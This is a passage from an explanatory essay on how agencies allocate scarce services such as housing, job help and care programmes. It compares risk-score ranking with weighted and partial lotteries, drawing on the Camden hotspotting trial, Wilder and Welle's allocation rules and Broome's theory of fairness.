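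An agency that already holds the records it needs may pay much less than a fifth of its budget for predictions, which makes individual scores more attractive. Inequality between areas can also be a weaker reason to target neighbourhoods than it appears. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) finds that individual targeting was still significantly valuable even in a highly segregated city, because high-risk people were spread widely enough. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also cite a study by Mashiat and colleagues in which eviction-prevention outreach did substantially better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

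### Accuracy and legitimacy

An agency could respond to these findings by predicting something else or by spending its money differently. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them on that basis. Officials who write priority rules by hand may have to discuss what a programme is for and weigh its goals against each other. Training a model for accuracy seems to make that discussion unnecessary, because whatever best predicts the chosen outcome becomes the policy.

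Wang and colleagues start from developers' promises that their tools are accurate, fair and efficient. The public accepts the tools on that understanding, so a tool that breaks these promises lacks legitimacy, whatever else legitimacy may require. Wang and colleagues then describe seven problems that they think arise from the method itself and that better engineering therefore cannot remove.

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because they plan to move to another city, in which case extra support will not keep them there. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case like Kleinberg and colleagues' umbrella example, where a forecast alone is enough to choose the best action. Other problems include poor performance on new populations, unequal errors between groups, and decisions that people cannot effectively challenge. The company Epic,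 for example, claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a 2021 study, the tool scored 0.63. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by then.

Wang and colleagues examined eight important tools, including Allegheny County's screening tool for child maltreatment, and found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in each. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. They suggest alternatives including simpler priority categories, more generous funding, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

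The evidence is stronger for some tools than for others, and for a life-insurance tool it was only partial or circumstantial on all seven points. Human judgement and hand-written rules also have faults, and Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The Swedish caseworkers did worse than the model they overrode, and the later trials in Colorado and Northampton County found some benefits when child-protection staff could see risk scores.

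The objection is most persuasive on questions that accuracy cannot settle, such as how much weight Allegheny County's housing score should give to homelessness. Wang and colleagues think a tool needs more justification when it imposes burdens, such as detention, than when it distributes opportunities. But they also think it needs more when the stakes are high and people have no alternative, which is often true of people who need housing.

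### Why learning who benefits requires random assignment

To rank people by benefit, an agency needs to know the average treatment effect for people with particular characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Ranking by risk produces little of the evidence required. In the invented case, the agency serves everyone with a risk of 0.8 and nobody with a risk of 0.2, so it cannot compare similar people with and without the service. Sharma and Wilder's correction also fails, because it divides by the probability of assignment, which is zero for everyone with a risk of 0.2.

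When staff use their discretion, some people may receive the service while others who look similar do not, but comparing the two groups can still mislead. If a caseworker gives training places to the most motivated jobseekers, those jobseekers may find work because of their motivation rather than the training. Rambjer notes that estimating benefit requires either randomised experiments or very detailed records, which are especially hard to obtain for job programmes because caseworkers decide who takes part.

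*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compares estimates that correct for how people came to receive a treatment with estimates that do not. The two methods identified the same people as worst off but different people as likely to benefit most, and they led to different decisions for 25.8 per cent of people.

Sharma and Wilder are more optimistic about ordinary administrative records, because ranking by benefit often did well in their simulation even with biased data. But the simulated ranking used information that no agency has, and they needed randomised trials to check the results. Wilder and Welle's randomised allocation rules would produce this kind of evidence, but an agency that uses one has to turn away some people it would otherwise have helped and help others instead.

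## The case for randomising in order to learn whether a programme works

Supporters of assigning some places by chance think the loss of targeting is worth accepting, because an agency that never tests a service may spend years giving it to the people in greatest need without preventing anything. A health programme in Camden, New Jersey, had a national reputation before researchers tested it in a randomised trial.

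### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital records to find patients with chronic illnesses who kept returning to hospital. This resembles ranking by risk, with past hospital use in place of a score. Fewer than one in 200 Camden residents qualified, but they accounted for 11 per cent of the city's hospital spending. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited these patients at home after they left hospital, went with them to medical appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits.

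Atul Gawande profiled the programme in the *New Yorker* in 2011, and federal money paid for versions of it in other cities. Before the trial produced results, the only evidence that the programme worked was two comparisons. One compared 36 patients' spending before and after they joined. The other compared 149 patients at four newer sites with similar patients who had not taken part. The Coalition agreed to a trial because it wanted to learn more about how its work affected readmissions, according to the Camden Coalition's *Healthcare hotspotting*.

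*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the trial, which enrolled 800 hospital patients between June 2014 and September 2017. Each had at least one earlier hospital stay in the previous six months. The trial randomly assigned half to the programme and half to usual care. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of the programme group and 61.7 per cent of the usual-care group had been readmitted. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 7.6 points. The programme did not measurably reduce days in hospital or hospital charges either.

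The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as much among the patients who received usual care. Patients had to have been admitted in the six months before enrolment to qualify, so the share started at 100 per cent and could only fall. If the researchers had only compared the programme's patients with their own past, they would have concluded that the programme reduced admissions.

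This is an example of regression to the mean. People chosen because a measurement is unusually high tend to be closer to average the next time they are measured, even without help. The patients in the trial averaged 1.75 admissions in the six months before the hospital stay at which they enrolled, compared with 0.74 in the six months before that. They joined at a bad time, and many would have improved without the programme. An evaluator who used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline would have found a 29-point *increase* in the share admitted.

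Agencies that select people during a crisis face the same problem. In the invented case of 100 applicants, comparing the people served with the people turned away made a useful service look harmful. A before-and-after comparison tends to overstate the benefit, and can make a useless service look effective.

The programme may still have had some effect. The trial was large enough to rule out a fall in readmissions of more than about six percentage points, but a smaller one could still be worth having. Staff also struggled to reach patients quickly. They met both targets, a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, for only 28 per cent of patients.

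Yang, Wiest and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Coalition, later reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023). They found that greater participation was associated with significantly lower readmission rates after 30 and 90 days. But the trial randomised only the offer of the programme, and patients who participate more may also have more stable lives. The finding therefore depends on how well the statistical adjustment accounted for such differences, which makes it weaker evidence than the original comparison.

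### Scarcity as a reason to randomise

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned about regression to the mean in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), using the example of a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor said the crackdown had saved 40 lives. But 1955 had been a record year for deaths, which was probably why the governor acted, and the number would probably have fallen somewhat without the crackdown. After comparing Connecticut with neighbouring states, Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect, though regression to the mean explained part of the fall.

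Campbell thought officials had good reasons to avoid evaluation. They usually promise that a reform will work, so an honest evaluation can only embarrass them, and "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance". His mock advice to "trapped administrators", who needed a favourable result whether or not their reform worked, was to start in the worst year and the worst place, because things would probably improve anyway. His serious advice was to campaign on the importance of the problem instead of the certainty of the answer. A politician could promise to try one policy for five years and switch to another if nothing improved.

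Campbell also saw shortages as an opportunity to randomise. When the Salk polio vaccine was new, researchers gave it to some children and injected others with salt water. Some of the children given salt water died who would have lived with the vaccine. Campbell argued that nobody could have accepted this if there had been enough vaccine for every child. But most children had to go without that year anyway, so choosing by chance who received the vaccine deprived no additional children of it, and showed whether it worked. He called randomisation "the most democratic and moral means of allocating scarce resources".

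Campbell suggests randomising in two other situations. Governments often try a policy in a few areas first, and a public lottery between matched pairs of areas could decide which ones. Governments also often introduce a reform in stages because they cannot start everywhere at once. If they randomise the order, the areas still waiting can serve as a comparison group. A Dutch trial of care for patients with problems in several parts of their lives uses this method. Its protocol, *Hotspotters Project* (2025), gives participants two to eight months of ordinary care before the new service begins, partly so that researchers can see how much their care use falls without it.

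The argument from scarcity is strongest against the complaint that a trial withholds help, because with 30 places and 100 applicants, 70 people go without under any rule. But a lottery changes which 70 go without, and an equal lottery leaves out most of the people at highest risk. Campbell accepted that randomisation would sometimes be politically impossible or morally unjustified. In those cases he recommended giving the service to the neediest people and comparing those on either side of the cutoff, or drawing lots only among people close to it.

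### Giving people unequal chances

Wilder and Welle look for a compromise that covers everyone. In a January 2026 letter, *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, they call ranking by risk "predictive allocation" and consider what goals such systems should have. In their 2025 study, they argue that predictive accuracy is only one of these goals. Finding out which programmes work could matter more than making each programme's list more accurate.

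Agencies mostly rank people by need and occasionally run a trial in which need plays no part. Other rules fall between these extremes, giving everyone some chance of a place but giving people in greater need a better chance.

In the invented case, suppose the agency gives the 30 people at a risk of 0.8 a 0.7 chance of a place, the 30 people at 0.5 a 0.2 chance, and the 40 people at 0.2 a 0.075 chance. The expected number of places is

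30 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.075 = 21 + 6 + 3 = 30.

These chances are illustrative and not optimised. Targeting utility is how well an allocation reaches the people the agency wants to reach, measured here as the expected number of recipients who would have suffered the bad outcome without help. Under this rule, that number is 21 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 20.4. Ranking by risk reaches 24, so the rule keeps 85 per cent of the targeting utility of ranking. An equal lottery reaches 14.1, or 59 per cent.

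As before, suppose the service cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. The agency still can't simply compare the winners with the losers, because the winners started with higher risks. But it knows everyone's chances of winning and can use those chances to correct the comparison.

Only three of the 40 people at a risk of 0.2 are expected to win, so each winner has to stand in for about 13 people (1 ÷ 0.075). Each winner at 0.8 stands in for only 1.4 people (1 ÷ 0.7). With these weights, the expected number of bad outcomes if all 100 people received the service is

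21 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 + 6 × 0.375 ÷ 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.075 = 18 + 11.25 + 6 = 35.25.

The same calculation for the losers, dividing by their chances of losing, gives 47. The difference, 11.75 percentage points, is the true average treatment effect.

### Why very small chances are costly

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one round. If one of the three winners at 0.2 has a bad outcome, that person adds 13 bad outcomes to the total. The smaller the chance of winning, the more the result depends on a few people's luck.

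Statisticians have worked out the lowest variance that an estimate of the average treatment effect can achieve in a large sample. Variance measures how much an estimate would differ from one repetition of the study to the next. With n applicants, it is at least V/n, where

V = E[Var(Y(1)|X)/p(X) + Var(Y(0)|X)/(1 − p(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)²].

Here p(X) is the assignment probability for someone with characteristics X. Var(Y(1)|X) and Var(Y(0)|X) are the variances of outcomes with and without the service among people with those characteristics. The last term measures how much their treatment effect, τ(X), differs from the average effect, τ, and does not depend on the agency's choice of p.

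The first term divides by p because we observe what happens with the service for only a share p of people. The second divides by 1 − p because we observe what happens without it only for the rest. If both variances are equal, the agency's choice of p affects V only through 1/p + 1/(1 − p). This sum is lowest when p is 0.5, where it equals 4. It rises to about 11 when p is 0.1, 101 when p is 0.01, and 1,001 when p is 0.001, and it grows in the same way when p approaches 1. Under ranking by risk, every p is 0 or 1, so V is infinite and the bound rules out estimating the average effect without further assumptions.

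An equal lottery for 30 places gives everyone a chance of 0.3, and the variance term is 1/0.3 + 1/0.7 = 4.76. For the mixed rule, the average across the three groups is

0.3 × 4.76 + 0.3 × 6.25 + 0.4 × 14.41 = 9.07.

This is about 1.9 times as large, so the agency would need about 1.9 times as many applicants for an equally precise estimate. More than half of the total comes from the people with the smallest chance, 0.2.

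The real penalty may be lower, because outcomes vary more for some people than for others. An event with probability r has a variance of r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.5 and 0.16 when r is 0.2. Suppose again that the service cuts every risk by a quarter. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, the agency would need about 520 applicants under an equal lottery and about 830 under the mixed rule, or 1.6 times as many.

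A larger study can still lead to fewer preventable bad outcomes. For every 100 applicants, ranking by risk prevents 6 bad outcomes on average, the mixed rule 5.1 and the equal lottery about 3.5. A study of 830 applicants under the mixed rule therefore allows about 7 bad outcomes that ranking by risk would have prevented, while a study of 520 under the equal lottery allows about 13. The mixed rule does take longer to show whether the service works. If the service has no effect, neither rule leads to any extra bad outcomes.

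### Finding the best rule

An agency needs an assumption about the two variances in the formula before it can choose the chances. It usually cannot know before the study how much outcomes will vary among people who receive the service. By default, Wilder and Welle assume only that neither variance exceeds a shared ceiling, and they prepare for the worst case, in which both reach it for everyone. The ceiling then multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which rule is best.

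An agency with good records can narrow this down. It can estimate how much outcomes vary without the service, and it may be willing to assume that the service never makes anyone worse off on average. For someone with a risk of 0.2, the service could then only lower the risk, which would also lower the variance. For someone at 0.8, it could bring the risk down to 0.5, where the variance is higher. If such assumptions are wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but remains right on average. Wilder and Welle allow for these assumptions with two weights, a₁ and a₀, both equal to 1 by default.

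The agency then solves the following problem:

minimise E[a₁(X)/p(X) + a₀(X)/(1 − p(X))]

subject to E[p(X)u(X)] ≥ c and E[p(X)] ≤ b.

Here u(X) is the value of serving someone with characteristics X. It can be a risk score, an estimate of benefit or a set of points that officials wrote by hand. The first condition sets a floor, c, on targeting utility, and the second sets a cap, b, on the share of people served. A further condition keeps each person's chance of being served at least slightly above 0 and below 1. In the invented case, b is 0.3 and c is 0.204, which is 85 per cent of the utility of ranking by risk.

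Raising the floor step by step produces a series of rules, each giving the most precise estimate possible for its level of targeting. Wilder and Welle leave the choice among them to policymakers. The first steps away from ranking by risk tend to sacrifice little utility. Lowering someone's chance of being served from 1 to 0.9 gives up a tenth of the utility of serving them, but reduces their variance term from infinity to about 11. On Allegheny County's data, rules that kept 90 per cent of the best possible utility often needed less than twice as many people as a standard trial.

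### Deciding one applicant at a time

The problem seems to require the agency to consider all its applicants together, although people usually apply one by one. Wilder and Welle avoid this by attaching a price to each condition. Economists and mathematicians call these prices dual variables. One price, λ, rewards the rule for targeting utility, and the other, μ, charges it for using up places. With the right prices, the agency can treat each applicant as a separate problem and choose the chance p that minimises

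a₁/p + a₀/(1 − p) − λup + μp.

The first two terms favour a chance near 0.5. The last two push the chance up if serving this person is worth more than the price of a place, and down if it is worth less. When both weights are 1, the best chance satisfies

1/(1 − p)² − 1/p² = λu − μ.

In the invented case with the 85 per cent floor, λ is about 197 and μ is about 146. The best chances for the three groups are 0.73, 0.14 and 0.10. These reach as many people headed for a bad outcome as the illustrative rule does, but lower the variance term from 9.07 to 8.56. Most of the improvement comes from raising the smallest chance.

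Once the agency has the two prices, it can also calculate a chance for someone whose risk does not match any of the three groups:

| Risk | Chance of a place |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |

Plotted against risk, these chances form an S-shaped curve. They change slowly at low and high risks and quickly near 0.74, where serving someone is worth just enough to justify using a place. A higher floor makes the middle of the curve steeper, until it approaches the jump from 0 to 1 that ranking by risk produces. Compared with ranking, the rule mainly moves places from people just above the cutoff to people just below it, so two applicants with nearly equal scores on opposite sides of the cutoff have much more similar chances.

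The agency estimates the prices from past applicants' records and does not need to know what happened to those applicants. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. The number of records needed depends on how many conditions the agency sets and does not increase with how much it knows about each person.

When each person gets a separate draw, the rule meets its budget only on average. If the agency in the invented case ran 100 separate draws with chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.075, the number of winners would differ from 30 by four or more in about a third of rounds. An agency with exactly 30 places and a complete list could avoid this by drawing 21, 6 and 3 names from the three groups. An agency that fills vacancies as they arise would need some spare places or a waiting list.

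### Fairness conditions and narrower questions

Agencies can add other conditions to the same problem, though each involves its own trade-off. They could require two groups of people to have similar average chances of a place, or similar average targeting utility.

Suppose the 100 applicants belong to two groups of 50. The first group has 20 people at a risk of 0.8 and the second has 10. Each group also has 15 people at 0.5, and everyone else is at 0.2. Under the illustrative rule, the average chance is 36 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. A condition that limits the gap to five percentage points would lower chances in the first group and raise them in the second. If the rule takes group membership into account, two people with the same score but in different groups would have different chances. The agency has to decide whether that is fairer before it writes the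 condition. In the county's data, a condition on utility for Black and White people reduced precision only slightly, because their scores had similar distributions.

If an agency only wants to know whether the service works for people at highest risk, it doesn't need to randomise among everyone else. In the invented case, it could give each person at 0.8 risk a 0.8 chance of a place, which uses 24 places, and give the other six to people at 0.5 risk. This keeps 92.5 per cent of the utility of ranking by risk. But the agency would not learn whether expanding the service to people at lower risk would do any good.

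### Why the rule does not adapt as results arrive

Many technology companies and researchers run experiments that adapt as results come in. A contextual bandit algorithm starts by trying different options on different people, then increasingly gives each person whatever has worked best so far for similar people. It is designed to minimise regret, the total shortfall compared with having known the best choice from the start. This seems kinder than a fixed lottery, since later applicants benefit from what was learned from earlier ones.

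Wilder and Welle give several reasons for preferring a rule that stays the same throughout. A bandit algorithm optimises a single measure of success, but policymakers may have goals that they cannot reduce to one measure. Many think it worthwhile to offer help to people in great need even if others would benefit more, and an algorithm that counts only improved outcomes would move help away from those in great need.

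A bandit algorithm is also designed mainly to decide who should receive a service. An agency may care more about whether to offer the service at all, which requires a good estimate of the average effect. Some researchers have designed bandit algorithms that serve both purposes, including one for choosing which tax returns to audit, but these still need to experiment and update as they go.

A further difficulty is that social programmes often serve few people, so the algorithm's early exploration could resemble an ordinary trial, with the same loss of targeting that made officials reluctant to run one. Wilder and Welle's floor guarantees a chosen level of average targeting from the first day.

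Finally, results can take a long time. If Allegheny County judged its housing by the events that its score predicts over twelve months, it would fill a year's places before it had complete results for the first recipient. An agency may also be unable to change its procedures often. A fixed rule adds only one step, which converts the existing score into a probability of receiving a place.

The disadvantage of a fixed rule is that if early results suggested a service was harming people, the rule would keep assigning places until officials intervened, whereas a bandit algorithm would begin to assign fewer people to it. An agency that adopts a fixed rule therefore needs to decide in advance when it will look at the results and which results would lead it to stop.

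## The case for randomising because several people have a claim

Jain and colleagues think an agency should often keep allocating a service by lottery even when it no longer needs the lottery to learn whether the service works, because ranking by risk is unfair to some of the people it turns away. They take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Broome, who argued in his 1990 paper *Fairness* that a lottery can be the right way to allocate something scarce even when nobody doubts the facts about each candidate.

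### Claims, rights and benefits

Broome considers cases in which there is not enough of a good, such as kidneys for transplant, for everyone who is a candidate for it. He divides the reasons for giving it to a particular person into three kinds, and Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, gives an example of each. The first kind concerns total benefit. A parent who wins a laptop in a raffle might give it to a daughter who is learning to program, because her brother could then enjoy the games she designs. The second kind is a right. A traveller lost in a desert who had the foresight to buy the last bottle of water has a right to it, and can therefore decide what happens to it. The third kind is a claim, by which Broome means a duty that others owe to the person herself. If a shipwreck leaves a seven-year-old and an eighteen-year-old with one life preserver, most people would say the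 younger child should use it first, because she needs it more.

Unlike a right, a claim does not settle who gets the good, since two patients can both have a claim to the only kidney. On Broome's theory, the patient who would gain less from the kidney still has a claim to it, and a hospital that simply overrides that claim has not treated her fairly. Someone who cares only about total benefit would see no reason to consider her further once the hospital had worked out who would gain more.

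Broome did not give a full account of what creates a claim. Piller writes in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome mentioned needs, rights such as the right to life, and debts of gratitude, and otherwise relied on ordinary judgement. Need alone does not always create a claim. Piller might need an onion to cook dinner, but hardly anyone owes him one, except perhaps a neighbour he has helped. A housing agency that sets eligibility rules and invites people to apply is more like that neighbour than a stranger, so it is reasonable to think that everyone who qualifies has some claim to a place.

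The theory's central principle is that claims should be "satisfied in proportion to their strength". If two people worked equally hard to produce something they can divide, each should get half; if one worked harder, that person should get more. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so an agency that gave nobody anything would be perfectly fair to people with equal claims. Broome accepts this because he thinks fairness is only one of the things that matter. People also have a reason to satisfy claims, and the more they satisfy the better. A doctor who has enough medicine for only one of two patients should treat one of them, even though that is unfair to the other.

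### What a chance is worth

When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome proposes giving each an equal chance of it, which he calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". The result is still unequal because only one patient gets the kidney, so a lottery is less fair than giving it to nobody. But a lottery is fairer than choosing a patient outright, because it treats the patients equally in one respect.

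Expected benefit cannot explain why the lottery is better. Suppose it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, and call the value of each outcome u. The expected value of tossing a coin is

½u + ½u = u,

which is the same as the value of picking the first patient because the surgeon happens to like her. Piller traces this objection to the economist Peter Diamond, who raised it in 1967 against a well-known argument for utilitarianism. Broome's main argument for his own theory is that it explains the value of lotteries better than any alternative he knows.

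Philosophers disagree about what "surrogate satisfaction" means. Some read Broome as saying that a chance is itself a share of the good, so that 100 people in an equal lottery for 30 places each receive three-tenths of a place. Jain and colleagues come close to this when they describe a chance as the next best thing to receiving the good. Piller thinks this reading of Broome is mistaken. He argues that a lottery partly meets the requirement of fairness but does not partly satisfy anyone's claim. On his reading, a family that loses a draw for a flat has received nothing, although the agency treated its claim the same as everyone else's. This is a more modest defence of lotteries, but it does not depend on persuading the family that its chance was worth having.

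### Two patients and one kidney

Exact ties are rare, especially when a computer calculates scores to several decimal places. Jain and colleagues imagine two patients who both have a claim to the only kidney, one with a survival probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.49. A hospital that ranks patients by survival gives the kidney to the first patient every time. Broome would regard this as unfair to the second. The patients would have had equal chances if their claims were exactly equal, and he finds it implausible that a very slightly weaker claim should leave one of them with no chance.

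He has a further argument, which Piller also finds persuasive. If lotteries were right only for exact ties, the slightest difference between two claims would outweigh the fairness a lottery provides, and fairness would hardly matter. Anyone who thinks fairness is important should expect it to justify a lottery even when the claims differ by two percentage points.

Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have larger chances. In this case the chances would be 51 and 49 per cent. If the figures are the patients' chances of surviving with the kidney, and neither could survive without it, the expected number of survivors is

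0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.5002,

compared with 0.51 if the first patient always gets it. Over 1,000 such pairs, the hospital would lose about ten lives by using the lottery. It would also avoid telling 1,000 people that they had no chance because of a difference their doctors might not be able to measure.

The theory gives less support to lotteries when claims differ greatly in strength. Wu describes a patient who would gain one year from a transplant and another who would gain about nineteen. A lottery with chances of 1/20 and 19/20 could still give the kidney to the first patient, which seems very unfair to the second. If they would gain nine and eleven years, a win for the patient who would gain less would be much easier to accept. Piller notes that Broome recommended lotteries only when claims are "equal or roughly equal", and that how close they must be is a matter of judgement.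 The philosopher Brad Hooker bases an objection on the unequal cases, but on Piller's interpretation Broome could agree with him about those cases.

Before comparing people's claims, an agency also has to decide what they have a claim to, and it cannot work this out from risk scores. Piller gives the example of a young patient and an old one. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's is stronger. If they have a claim to medical attention when they are ill, age makes no difference. Similarly, if housing applicants have a claim to protection from homelessness, someone with a risk of 0.8 has a much stronger claim than someone with a risk of 0.2. If everyone who meets the eligibility rules has a claim to be housed, their claims may be roughly equal, and a lottery with equal chances would respect them.

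### Turning claims into chances

Jain and colleagues draw two conditions from Broome's theory. People with stronger claims should have a better chance of receiving the good, and stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones. To make the conditions exact, they give each person i a claim cᵢ between 0 and 1 and suppose that an agency fills its places one at a time. In each round, person i has a probability wᵢ of being the next one chosen. For everyone still waiting, the rule must satisfy

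cᵢ > cⱼ ⟹ wᵢ > wⱼ  and  cᵢ > 0 ⟹ wᵢ > 0.

The simplest rule that does so sets each person's probability equal to their claim divided by the total of all the claims still waiting.

If the strength of a claim equals the risk, three people, one from each risk group in the invented case of 100 applicants, have claims of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. If the agency has one place and sets each person's chance in proportion to their claim, the chances are 0.8/1.5, 0.5/1.5 and 0.2/1.5, or 53, 33 and 13 per cent. The person at 0.8 has four times the chance of the person at 0.2.

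If a second place becomes available, the agency removes the winner and recalculates the chances. Suppose the person at 0.8 got the first one. The remaining claims add up to 0.7, so the other two people have chances of 71 and 29 per cent. Across all possible first winners, the three people have an 88, 77 and 35 per cent chance of getting one of the two places. The person at 0.8 now has only two and a half times the chance of the person at 0.2, because nobody can win twice. Each draw is still proportional to the remaining claims, but the overall chances become more equal as more places become available.

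Ranking by risk fails both conditions. It gives no chance to anyone below the cutoff, however close they are, and treats them all alike, although some have much stronger claims than others. An equal lottery gives everyone a chance but fails the first condition, because someone with a risk of 0.8 gets the same chance as someone with a risk of 0.2.

With all 100 applicants and 30 places, the weighted lottery gives the three groups chances of roughly 47, 33 and 15 per cent. It reaches between 17 and 18 of the 47 people headed for a bad outcome, compared with 24 under ranking and about 14 under an equal lottery. Wilder and Welle's rules also meet both conditions, but the chances of 70, 20 and 7.5 per cent in the earlier illustration are much further from proportional. An agency could also drop such a rule once it had its answer, whereas an agency that accepts Jain and colleagues' argument has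 a reason to hold a lottery for as long as places are scarce.

### Lotteries for only some of the places

Jain and colleagues accept that very unequal claims are a problem for a full weighted lottery. If one patient has a 0.99 chance of survival and another has 0.01, they think an agency may reasonably decide without a lottery. They therefore propose a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by lot.

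Suppose an agency has k places and wants to allocate k′ of them by lot among n′ people. It gives the first k − k′ places to the people at the top of the list. It then holds the weighted draw among the n′ people whose claims are closest to the cutoff, which is the claim of the last person who would get a place under ranking. Jain and colleagues often use a version in which half the places are given directly and the draw includes as many people as there are places in total. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, the top 125 are certain to get a place. The next 250 compete for the other 125 places, so their chances average one half, and the bottom 625 have no chance.

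The people ranked 126th to 250th lose from this arrangement, because ranking would have given all of them a place. The people ranked 251st to 375th gain a chance they would not have had. Broome recommended lotteries for roughly equal claims, so if claims in the middle of the list are close together, this arrangement fits his advice better than the full lottery does. But the applicant ranked 375th still has a chance of nearly a half while the applicant ranked 376th has none, though their claims may be almost identical. An agency could reduce this gap by widening the draw and giving people near the bottom of it very small chances, which would bring the arrangement closer to Wilder and Welle's S-shaped curve.

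### Errors that a fixed rule repeats

Jain and colleagues' second reason for randomising is that the agency does not know how strong each claim is, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A model can only estimate what will happen to someone from what happened to similar people. Each person's future happens only once, so nobody can check whether the risk for that person was really 0.8. The agency may also have chosen the wrong outcome to predict, or have records that reflect past discrimination. In a widely used American census dataset, 95 per cent of people have recorded characteristics that match both someone with a high income and someone with a low one, so no model could separate the two using those characteristics alone.

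An agency that always serves the highest scores acts as though such errors did not exist. Someone whose records understate their need will lose this year, and again next year if the records and the model stay the same. A lottery does not correct the mistake, but it gives that person a chance each time. Suppose the person listed at 0.2 in the three-person example should have been at 0.8. Under ranking, they never get the place. In a weighted lottery they have a 13 per cent chance, which is still far less than they deserve, but their chance of winning at least once in five separate lotteries of the same kind is 51 per cent.

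Broome thought that an expert who knew every claim exactly and understood fairness would still hold a lottery. The argument from error, by contrast, would no longer apply if predictions were perfect, and it is strongest where predictions are least reliable. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to find the people whose scores an agency should trust least, as alternatives to randomising near the cutoff.

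Jain and colleagues test all three methods on Swiss records from 2003. They measure the strength of a person's claim by how likely that person is to stay unemployed for at least a year without help. The dataset covers 78,294 jobseekers who did not receive help, 44 per cent of whom stayed unemployed that long. They suppose that an agency has places for a quarter of the jobseekers.

One method uses disagreement among models to decide who enters a lottery. The agency trains the same kind of model several times, each time on a different random half of its past records, and each version selects the applicants it ranks in the top quarter. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions. Anyone selected by all 11 gets a place directly. The remaining places go by weighted lottery, with each person's weight equal to the share of versions that selected them, so someone whom no version selected has no chance.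 If two applicants are competing for one remaining place, and nine versions selected the first while two selected the second, their chances are 9/11 and 2/11, or 82 and 18 per cent.

The amount of chance then depends on how stable the model is. With logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, Jain and colleagues drew lots for 14 per cent of the places, among 7 per cent of the people. With single decision trees, which change a great deal when the training records change, the figures were 74 per cent of the places and 39 per cent of the people. An applicant can reasonably complain about losing a place because the agency happened to train its model on one half of its files rather than the other, and this method addresses that complaint directly. It also reduced precision very little in the Swiss data.

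Versions of a model can also agree and all be wrong. Jain and colleagues found one jobseeker who did not stay unemployed even though every version rated this very likely, and another for whom every version made the opposite mistake. Both had unusual records. The third method therefore looks for outliers, people with few counterparts in the training data. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures how unusual a new case is compared with past ones. The agency then takes any places that ranking would have given to outliers and allocates them by a lottery in which every outlier has an equal chance.

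This is the least convincing of the three methods. In the Swiss data it entered about 20 per cent of people in a draw for only 1 to 3 per cent of the places, because few outliers ranked in the top quarter. Each outlier therefore had a chance of between about 1 and 4 per cent. A jobseeker with unusual records and a very high score would go from a certain place to almost no chance of one, while people with ordinary records and lower scores would keep theirs. Giving every outlier the same chance also ignores differences in the strength of their claims, which breaks the first of Jain and colleagues' own conditions. If an agency knows that it cannot score someone reliably, having a member of staff review the case may treat that person better than giving them a small chance in a draw.

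Staff decisions already involve some randomness. Judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and even with their own earlier decisions. Jain and colleagues do not think this can replace a lottery, because human inconsistency does not distribute places according to people's claims. In many settings, social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

### People whom every agency turns down

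A mistake matters more when several decision-makers share it. Being turned down by one employer is a setback, but if every employer uses similar software, the same people may be turned down everywhere. Kathleen Creel, one of Jain's co-authors, wrote about this problem with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in 2022. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies bought hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue. Even if the vendor adapts its model for each company, the results may be closely related.

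Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of the people who should get help. Three agencies using that model all miss the same 20 per cent, but if they use three equally flawed models whose errors are unrelated, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of them. Citing Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 work on shared models, Jain and colleagues note that decision-makers also lose out if they all keep choosing the same people, because they never learn how anyone else would have done.

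Researchers measure the problem with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people turned down by every one of several decision-makers. Let oᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ be 1 if decision-maker j accepts person i, and 0 if not. With m decision-makers, the rate is

SER = Eᵢ[1(oᵢ⁽¹⁾ = 0) × 1(oᵢ⁽²⁾ = 0) × … × 1(oᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ = 0)].

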